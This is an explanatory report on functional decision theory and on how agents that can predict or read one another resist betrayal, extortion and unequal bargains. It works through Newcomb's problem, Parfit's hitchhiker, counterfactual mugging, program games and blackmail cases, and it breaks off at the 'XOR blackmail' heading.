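# Functional decision theory and protection against exploitation among agents that can predict one another

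## Background: prediction, commitment and three ways to be exploited

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose decisions other agents can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. They claimed, among other things, that an agent who follows it can cooperate with agents like itself and resist blackmail without a contract or other binding device. Separate work in game theory and logic studies computer programs that read one another's source code before they act. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs of this kind that cooperate with one another and that no opponent can double-cross. How much protection either approach gives depends on what one means by exploitation, which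 takes some ordinary game theory to clarify.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts.

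The same entry has a friendlier version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must either hand over a cap or keep it, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose that each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 3. Handing over then costs 1 and receiving brings 3, so an exchange leaves each of them 2 better off. Call handing over "cooperating" and keeping "defecting", and the possible gains are these, with your own listed first:

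| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Any other numbers would create the same dilemma as long as a lone defector does best, followed by two cooperators, two defectors and then a lone cooperator.

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting gets you 1 more either way. Game theorists say that one option strictly dominates another when it does better whatever the other players do, so here defection strictly dominates cooperation. You can work this out from your own payoffs, without knowing what the other player wants or whether they are rational.

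Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players defect, one who switches alone drops from 0 to −1. If both cooperate, one who switches alone rises from 2 to 3, and if only one cooperates, that player can rise from −1 to 0 by defecting. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each instead of 0. Flood and Dresher seem to have taken this as evidence against the view that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions.

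Ordinary players therefore defect, where "ordinary" means that they choose separately and only once, cannot bind themselves to a choice in advance, and cannot see each other's reasoning. If they played repeatedly, they could punish a defection in later rounds, which would give even selfish players a reason to cooperate, as John Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher about their hundred-round game.

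### Commitment

Letting the players move in turn does not help. David Hume described two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each would benefit from the other's help at harvest. But once the first farmer has received help, returning it would only lower his payoff by 1. His neighbour foresees this and does not help him, and both lose their harvests. A promise to return the favour would make no difference, because the first farmer would have the same reason to break it.

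Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied how people make such promises hold. One of his examples is a legal privilege, the "right" of a corporation to be sued. A firm that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money, since a lender would have only its promise to repay. The prospect of a suit gives the firm a reason to repay, and the lender can see that reason in advance. A commitment, in this sense, is a binding restriction on one's later actions that others can observe. It does not change what others do if they cannot see it, and they have no reason to believe it if one can cancel it at will.

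Suppose that the farmer with the early corn can bind himself to help tomorrow if, and only if, his neighbour helps today. The neighbour then gets 2 by helping and 0 by not helping, so he helps. The commitment has to be conditional, because if the farmer bound himself to help in any case, the neighbour would stay at home and collect 3.

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most methods are ambiguous or unsure, or work only occasionally. Much of FDT's appeal comes from this lack of reliable ways to commit. Yudkowsky and Soares consider relying on ad hoc precommitments inelegant, expensive and impractical, and FDT is meant to work without them.

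### When players can predict or read one another

The dominance argument compares the two rows of the table while holding the column fixed. That is reasonable when the other player's choice has nothing to do with yours. But if the other player predicts your move, cooperating when they expect you to cooperate and defecting otherwise, their choice depends on what you would do. If their prediction is perfect, the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects cannot occur.

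The forecast does not have to be perfect to matter. If it is right with probability *p*, whichever move a player makes, players who cooperate average 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and players who defect average 3(1 − *p*). Cooperators do better when *p* is above two thirds. At 90 per cent accuracy, they average 1.7 and defectors average 0.3.

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether such averages give a single player a reason to cooperate. The forecast already exists when you choose, so your move will not alter it, and defecting still brings 1 more whichever forecast was made. This dispute remains open, as does the one over Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is closely similar. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a box, or left it empty, depending on what it expected you to take.

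Agents that can read one another's source code or decision procedure before acting can do more than forecast each other's choices. This report calls such agents transparent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes AI model weights, company bylaws and constitutions among the things that players might inspect in this way. The philosopher David Gauthier used "transparent" for a player whose intentions others can see completely. People are at best translucent, though firms and governments that must deliberate in public may come closer to transparency.

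When two agents each choose a move by predicting the other's, their rules may not determine what they do. If your rule is "do the same as the other player" and the other player's rule is "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If you both follow "do the same", mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the rules, so either could happen. One therefore has to specify a procedure by which each agent arrives at a move, and show that the procedure ends.

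### Acts, policies and programs

An act is a single move, such as helping with the harvest. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation an agent might make. The farmer with the early corn has two acts available tomorrow but four policies: always help, never help, do as the neighbour did, or do the opposite. If he evaluates his acts tomorrow, returning the neighbour's help is a loss of 1. If he evaluates his policies today, and the neighbour can tell which policy he has, "do as the neighbour did" is worth 2 to him and "never help" is worth 0. These results are consistent because they answer different questions, and much of the argument over FDT is about which question a rational agent should ask.

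In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts for the player. Unlike the farmer's policy, which responds to what his neighbour has done, a program can respond to the whole procedure by which its opponent will decide. A program also runs as written, even if its author would later prefer a different move. This removes a worry that the Stanford entry raises about transparent human beings, who might not carry out a visible intention if they would do better by ignoring it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat programs as commitment devices that both sides can inspect.

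The simplest program that cooperates cautiously does so only if its opponent's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two players who both submit it get 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the program game, although it is not one of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Your choice of program affects your opponent's move by ordinary cause and effect, because your opponent's program reads what you submitted.

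### Betrayal, extortion and unequal bargains

Writers on this subject use "exploitation" for several things that have little in common except a loser.

A player is betrayed when they cooperate and the other player defects. If Bill hands over his blue cap and Rose keeps her red one, he loses 1 and she gains 3.

Extortion means gaining from a threat made only because the person making it expects the target to give in. In Schelling's example, a stranger comes to a house, demands $10, and threatens to stab himself on the porch if the householder refuses. He would gain nothing from stabbing himself, so the threat is worth making only if he thinks the householder will pay. By contrast, someone who would want to fight back if attacked is only giving the other side information when they warn that they will.

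An unequal bargain arises when one side accepts poor terms because the other committed first. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and the seller accepts $16,000. The contract has to be firm because, as Schelling pointed out, the seller might otherwise offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If the seller had committed first, at $19,000, the buyer would have paid that. If each had committed before learning of the other's commitment, there would have been no sale.

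The losses differ in kind. Bill would have been better off keeping his cap. The householder who pays is $10 poorer than if the stranger had never come. The seller has gained from the sale, assuming she would have sold the house for less, but she has gained less than she might have. Refusing the buyer's offer would punish him, but she would also lose the sale.

An agent protected from one of these can still be exploited in the other ways. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, which covers only betrayal. A person who defects against everybody meets this definition but might still give $10 to the man on the porch. A householder known for ignoring threats might still hand a cap to a stranger who keeps his own. Someone protected from both betrayal and threats could still sell at $16,000, because a buyer who has committed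 to a price breaks no agreement and threatens only not to buy.

The remedies can work against each other. In Schelling's example of the secret ballot, a voter who cannot prove how she voted cannot sell her vote, because the buyer has no way to check it. For the same reason, nobody can usefully threaten her over it. With an open ballot, she could make a credible promise but would lose her protection from coercion. Agents that can read one another face a similar tradeoff, because whatever makes an agent easy to trust may also make it easy to threaten if others can see that it is ready to give in.

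### Three theories of choice and three ways to seek protection

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. An agent who follows FDT chooses the output of its decision function that gives the best expected result, counting everything that depends on that output, including other agents' predictions.

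Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theories in a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who reason identically but sit in separate rooms. With the payoffs above, two CDT agents defect and get 0 each, because neither one's move causes the other's. Two EDT agents cooperate and get 2 each, because each agent's cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate. Two FDT agents also cooperate and get 2 each, because a single decision function produces both moves. EDT and FDT differ on other problems, notably certain kinds of blackmail.

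This leaves three approaches for agents that can predict one another. Defenders of FDT recommend reasoning about policies, so that the agent acts as it would have wished to bind itself to act and relies on others to predict that it will. A causal decision theorist can still judge acts by their effects and blame the farmers' ruined harvest on a lack of commitments, which contracts, reputations or agents under fixed instructions could supply. Or a player can submit a conditional program that cooperates once it has verified that its opponent will. The program does this whatever decision theory its author holds.

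## The case for functional decision theory

### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin each receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does can affect her twin's choice. Whatever her twin chooses, she gets $1,000 more by defecting, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they both leave with $1,000.

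An FDT agent reasons that she and her twin are following a single course of reasoning, and that she is choosing its outcome for both of them. She gets $1,000,000 if they both cooperate and $1,000 if they both defect, so she cooperates, and so does her twin. She cares only about her own winnings, so she would defect, just as a CDT agent does, against an opponent whose choice had nothing to do with hers.

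An EDT agent also cooperates, because she treats her choice as evidence about her twin. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the wrong reason to cooperate, and that it leads to mistakes in other cases.

### Three rules for evaluating a choice

All three theories are versions of expected utility theory. For each act, the agent averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each would be if she took that act, and then picks the act with the highest average. The theories differ in how they define "if she took that act".

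Write *V* for the value of the outcome, E for a probability-weighted average, *x* for what the agent has observed and *a* for the act under consideration. The agent picks the *a* that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

- EDT: E( *V* | Act = *a*, Obs = *x* )
- CDT: E( *V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x* )
- FDT: E( *V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*) )

An EDT agent evaluates an act *a* by conditioning on it. She adds "I do *a*" to what she has observed and asks how well off she should then expect to be.

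A CDT agent evaluates an act by intervening on it. This operation, written "do", comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent sets the act to *a*, follows the arrows forward to revise whatever the act would cause, and leaves everything else unchanged, including earlier events, however closely they correlate with the act.

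An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, which takes her probabilities *P*, a graph *G* of what depends on what, and her observation *x*. The arrows in *G* represent logical as well as causal dependence, so when she sets the output to *a*, she revises both her own act and the behaviour of any copy or predictor that depends on the same function.

FDT also differs in treating the observation *x* as an input to the function, whereas an EDT or CDT agent takes it as an established fact when she calculates the average. This makes no difference in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody observes anything before choosing, but it matters a great deal in some of the problems below.

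All three rules recommend the same act when an act correlates only with its effects, but their recommendations can differ when someone else is predicting what the agent will do.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box, A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and she has since left.

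An FDT agent compares two outputs of her decision function. If the output is to take one box, the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled B, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If the output is to take both, B is full only if the predictor made a mistake, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes one box. An EDT agent gets the same two figures by conditioning on her act, and also takes one box.

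A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to B being full, and her act cannot change it. Taking only B is worth $1,000,000*p*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. But the predictor can follow this argument too, and usually leaves B empty. Over many such problems, CDT agents average $11,000.

Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Taking box A is like defecting, which gains the agent $1,000 whatever else happens, and a full box B is like a twin who cooperates, which is worth $1,000,000. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are the same problem. An FDT agent calculates that taking only box B is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The threshold is this low because the prize in B is a thousand times the sum in A.

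Still, an FDT agent knows that the money is either in the box or not, and she does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. So defenders of FDT have to explain why she lets the contents of the box vary when she imagines choosing differently.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, because they compute the same function. Neither calculator affects the other, and they need not have a common origin, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic separately. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it.

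Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the sum through the calculator. Correlation alone does not create subjunctive dependence. Her calculator and one in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

Newcomb's predictor resembles the second calculator. She has a model of the agent and bases her prediction on what the model does. If the model is perfect and the agent is deterministic, the model and the agent must make the same choice, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. If the model is slightly wrong, the dependence is weaker but still there, as it would be if a faulty circuit occasionally made one calculator display the wrong answer.

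This is also how defenders of FDT answer the argument from dominance, that taking two boxes beats taking one whatever the predictor has done. That argument changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. If one instead holds fixed the link between the prediction and the act, taking both boxes makes the agent poorer. They argue that every theory has its own way of imagining alternatives, and therefore its own version of dominance. If so, neither side can use its version as independent evidence for its theory. FDT's defenders have to show that their way of imagining alternatives serves the agent better.

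The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. CDT agents who know they are all CDT agents will stay at home, unless each expects the other nine to vote. An FDT agent in a group of FDT agents sees that the others are answering the same question she is, so she votes.

All of this assumes that the graph *G* is given. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet say how an agent should infer it from observation. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek raises the related difficulty that FDT requires a theory of what would follow if a function had an output it logically cannot have.

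### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT give the same answers in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and in Newcomb's problem, so neither case is a reason to prefer FDT to EDT. The traditional objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

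If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the EDT agent's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. She expects $990,000 if she refrains and $11,000 if she smokes, so she refrains. But refraining does nothing for her health, so a CDT agent smokes.

An FDT agent smokes too. The lesion does not model her or compute what she will decide, so when she imagines her decision function giving a different output, the probability that she has the lesion stays the same. Her enjoyment of smoking is then reason enough to smoke. She can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in this one, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper had thought no rational agent could consistently do.

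We can show without assuming FDT that the two problems differ. Suppose we offer a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box and one not to smoke. She will accept the first if it takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction, because it will cause the predictor to fill the box. She will refuse the second, because it will not change whether she gets cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", put little weight on it, and suggest that philosophers abandon it. The lesion works by changing what the agent wants, so the problem requires her not to know her own desires. And if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of anything.

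A simpler case is meant to make the same point. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose an EDT agent expects to take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, and she would be $900 worse off overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100. This is a more serious problem for EDT than the lesion case, because the agent knows exactly what she wants. However, it depends on her starting with a peculiar belief about herself.

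### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem due to Derek Parfit, an FDT agent does better than agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. The driver cannot make her pay, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

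Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent already knows that she is safe, so paying would be evidence only that she had lost $1,000. Neither would pay, and if they know this about themselves, neither can honestly promise to, so the driver leaves them both in the desert.

An FDT agent asks which way of responding to a safe arrival would be best. There are two to compare:

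- If she is someone who pays, the driver believes her 99 per cent of the time and she pays $1,000, which contributes $990 to her expected loss. The driver wrongly leaves her behind 1 per cent of the time, which contributes $10,000. Her expected loss is $10,990.
- If she is someone who does not pay, the driver leaves her behind 99 per cent of the time and she gets a free ride the rest of the time. Her expected loss is $990,000.

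Hume's farmer with the early corn needed a binding contract to get his neighbour's help. An FDT agent in his place would not need one, as long as the neighbour could foresee that she would return the help.

### Choosing policies after an observation

The hitchhiker pays after she has already been rescued, which many people find admirable. They are usually less impressed by the transparent Newcomb problem, a version of Newcomb's problem devised by the philosopher Gary Drescher, although Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two cases are equivalent. In this version, the agent can see into both boxes and sees that both are full. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

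CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, since they can see that both are full and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent takes only B. Before she looks, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010, from a policy of leaving the $1,000 when B is full and taking it when B is empty. She expects $11,000 from a policy of always taking both. After she looks, she does not redo the calculation with "B is full" as a fixed fact, because her choice determines what her decision function outputs when it is given a full box, and the predictor worked out that output before deciding whether to fill B. If the output were to take both, B would probably be empty.

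The predictor has to base her prediction on what the agent would do if box B were full. If she tried to predict only whether the agent would take one box, an agent could make her wrong every time by taking one box only when B was empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a general remedy by letting predictions depend on the agent's decision rule rather than the decision itself.

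They also separate two features of FDT that are easy to run together. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before her observations came in. This takes more than thinking about policies. A hitchhiker who compared policies while treating her arrival in the city as settled would still refuse to pay, because every policy that pays after arrival costs her $1,000. She also has to leave her arrival out of the comparison. The other feature is logical dependence, which lets one agent's decision function settle what its copies do. MacDermott and colleagues apply each feature separately to CDT, EDT and FDT, with these results:

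| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent takes one box because her policy, which the predictor examined, helped cause the prediction. She still defects against her twin, whose policy shares an origin with hers but is not caused by it. Updatelessness is therefore enough to get a ride out of the desert, but cooperating with a twin also requires some sensitivity to non-causal dependence. In the table, an updateless EDT agent does as well as an FDT agent in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate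 substitute, and it does not require a theory of logical causes. The case for updatelessness therefore looks stronger than the case for FDT's particular dependence relation.

Ignoring what one has observed sounds like a defect, especially in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Wei Dai (2009) wrote a version as a short computer program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on heads. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. An agent who would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who would refuse always ends up with $100.

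After the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent to pay, and paying will bring the agent nothing in return. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, CDT and EDT agents would refuse, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. An updateless agent would still pay after the toss.

She still learns from experience in the ordinary way when it is useful. In Dai's second example, somebody draws balls one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and the agent predicts the colour of each. Her best policy is to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn, as a standard updating agent would. Her observations always determine which part of the policy she carries out, but they do not make her reconsider the policy.

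Choosing whole policies also helps agents coordinate. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if one goes left and the other goes right. An agent who considers only what to do on seeing a 1 has no basis for choosing, because the right direction depends on what she would do on seeing a 2. The policy "left on 1, right on 2" solves the problem. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure. The agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best one, and looks up the output it assigns to the input she received. Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer this form of FDT, but they use a simpler formula in their paper because both give the same answers to the problems it covers.

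### Three arguments for the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for taking one box even when both are visibly full.

Yudkowsky and Soares start by observing that CDT and EDT agents would both precommit to taking one box if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent Newcomb problem. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to doing something, it is rational to do it predictably without precommitting. On this view, it is a fault in CDT that a CDT agent would want to stop being one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a CDT agent who knows that somebody will soon copy her and make her play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. She would rewrite herself to cooperate before the copying, because the change would cause her copy to cooperate too, but not afterward, when it would no longer affect the copy. Yet her preferences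 and the possible outcomes of the game are the same at both times.

Some causal decision theorists accept this result and say that it can be rational to want to bind yourself and also rational to act otherwise if you haven't bound yourself. The argument from precommitment does not refute them, because they reject its premise that a good theory of choice should recommend its own continued use. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise in which the agent cooperates with her past self. She would then act the same way, but her reason would not come from the theory of choice.

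Another argument for FDT is that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, its agents never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent in the transparent problem would pay not to see into the boxes. If she could put on a blindfold before the predictor made its prediction, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold she takes both and expects $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because an agent can always disregard useless or misleading information. The argument works better against EDT than against CDT, because a CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them and so has no use for a blindfold here.

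Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on utility, since they think precommitment and information matter only for what they bring the agent. A predictor who understands the three theories will almost always leave the box empty for followers of CDT and EDT, and almost always fill it for followers of FDT. They say everyone can agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. It would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one you would want to hide from her. Schwarz's critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), identifies the underlying idea that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

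This argument compares kinds of agents, and a causal decision theorist can accept the comparison. She will say that an agent facing two full boxes gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one, and has to choose between those two sums. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to judge a theory of choice by how well its followers do or by how well it chooses among the options a person has when choosing.

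### Fair and unfair problems

Lewis, Gibbard and Harper replied instead that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Anyone can invent such a problem. Followers of a made-up "alphabetical decision theory", for example, would always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. They would do very well if a predictor gave them money and punished everyone else, but nobody would conclude that they were rational.

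Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair. If a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, then CDT and FDT agents will do badly, but this is no criticism of either theory. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the predictor responds only to the choice it predicts, however the agent arrives at it. A CDT agent would also have received the million if she had been going to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems as a whole, and say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

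The value of this claim depends on the definition of fairness, which remains informal. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent's "behaviour" has to include what she would do on seeing a full box, even if the box turns out to be empty. A causal decision theorist might say that rewarding people for hypothetical behaviour is close to rewarding them for the theory they hold. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a game in which somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent will always lose, and a CDT agent might win. The game seems rigged, yet the punishment depends only on what each player does. Critics have also proposed cases such as Bomb, in which the agent can see that the act FDT recommends will kill her.

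Death in Damascus avoids part of this dispute, because nobody in it receives a reward. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicts people perfectly and has already written down the city where he will look for her. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000,000. An FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

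A CDT agent cannot settle on a choice so easily. Whether she expects to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, Death is probably in the city she expects to choose, so she would do better to choose the other. On James Joyce's account of how a CDT agent should deliberate, she ends up 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay and 49.95 per cent confident that she will flee. Both options then look equally good to her, and she may do either. She therefore has nearly an even chance of spending $1,000 on a pointless journey.

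Yudkowsky and Soares then offer her, for $1, a random coin that Death cannot predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has an even chance of surviving. But she calculates as if Death's location were independent of her choice, which makes staying and fleeing each seem worth $499,500. The coin is also worth $499,500, so she will not pay a dollar for it, even though she knows she will die without it.

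This is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because the predictor treats everyone alike and the CDT agent still gives up a good chance of survival. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) build their case for FDT on problems of this kind, including one where CDT rules out the best option as dominated. An EDT agent also does well in these problems, as Levinstein and Soares acknowledge, so the problems are better evidence against CDT than for FDT in particular.

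### Where the theory came from

Philosophers had proposed most parts of FDT separately. In the 1980s, David Gauthier defended constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by double-crossing them. Gauthier argued that it is rational to acquire this disposition because others can to some extent see it and will deal only with people who have it. He also argued that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Soares and Fallenstein credit his later work with the idea of choosing among overall policies. Christopher Meacham proposed a similar procedure in 2010.

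The reasoning about twins has a predecessor in "superrationality", which Douglas Hofstadter described in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. Superrational players in a symmetrical game assume that they will all find the one correct answer, so each makes the move that would be best if everybody made it. Under FDT, this reasoning applies only if the other player's choice depends on the same decision function. Symmetry doesn't guarantee that, because two people in identical positions might well reason differently.

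Dai combined policies with logical dependence in 2009. He imagined an AI that knows its own source code and works out what would follow if its program returned a particular output on a given input. The consequences include the outputs of every other program that contains the same code or is logically equivalent to it. Dai's approach became known as updateless decision theory. According to Soares and Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently arrived at the idea of logical dependence. Spohn's version appeared in a 2012 article arguing that even causal decision theorists should take one box.

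Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, timeless decision theory, let the agent update on her observations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported his work with Soares, now regards this as a mistake. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces the article by Levinstein and Soares, describes FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory and a generalization of Dai's theory. FDT makes fewer philosophical commitments than the updateless theories and is meant to be easier to explain. MIRI's researchers tended to hold some of the updateless theories' additional commitments anyway, and did not consider any existing model of decision theory entirely satisfactory.

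## How policy reasoning answers threats

A driver who can predict the people he meets rescues those who will pay him, while a blackmailer with the same ability threatens those who will pay and leaves the others alone. An FDT agent tries to be someone who won't pay the blackmailer. Whether refusing protects her, and whether FDT recommends it, depends on how the blackmailer chooses his victims.

### Mechanical blackmail

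The main example is a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program himself. He would like the money but does not want to incriminate himself, so he first predicts, perfectly, whether she would pay if she received his demand. He starts the program if and only if he predicts that she would. The program then notifies her by letter, and she knows all of these facts.

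The program commits the blackmailer, in Schelling's sense, to carrying out the threat. Without it, his victim might hope that he was bluffing, because carrying out the threat would hurt him as much as her.

When the letter arrives, a CDT agent reasons that the program is already running and that nothing she does now will change that. She can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so she pays. An EDT agent takes the letter as given, compares the same two sums and pays too. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so he knows it is safe to threaten either of them. Both agents would have been better off as people who refuse, and both would have paid in advance for a binding commitment to refuse.

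An FDT agent asks what her decision function should output when its input is the blackmail letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. She therefore refuses, because the blackmailer foresees that too and never starts the program, so she loses nothing.

Refusing looks better in this calculation because of a situation in which no letter comes, so she has nothing to refuse. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that FDT here evaluates an act only by cases in which the agent does not perform it, and he thinks that anyone who has received such a demand should pay. But if the blackmailer is infallible, someone who would refuse never receives one.

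An updateless CDT agent would also refuse, because the policy she adopts in advance affects what the blackmailer predicts. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant, retro blackmail, in which updatelessness does not protect a CDT agent. The agent is a computer program that trades stocks. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He has stolen a copy of its original source code and will use it to predict how the program will respond. After the theft, but before he decides whether to attack, the program can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

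A CDT program declines to make itself unable to pay, because rewriting itself would have no effect on the stolen copy or on what the researcher concludes from it. If he is going to attack anyway, a program that cannot pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a program sure its copy would also decline might spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten. A program that recognises logical dependence expects the copy to reach the same conclusion it does, so it makes the change. The researcher can tell from the old code that it would, and he does not attack. Choosing policies is therefore enough against a blackmailer who responds to the agent's present policy, but an agent facing one who works from an old copy must also recognise logical dependence.

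### XOR blackmail

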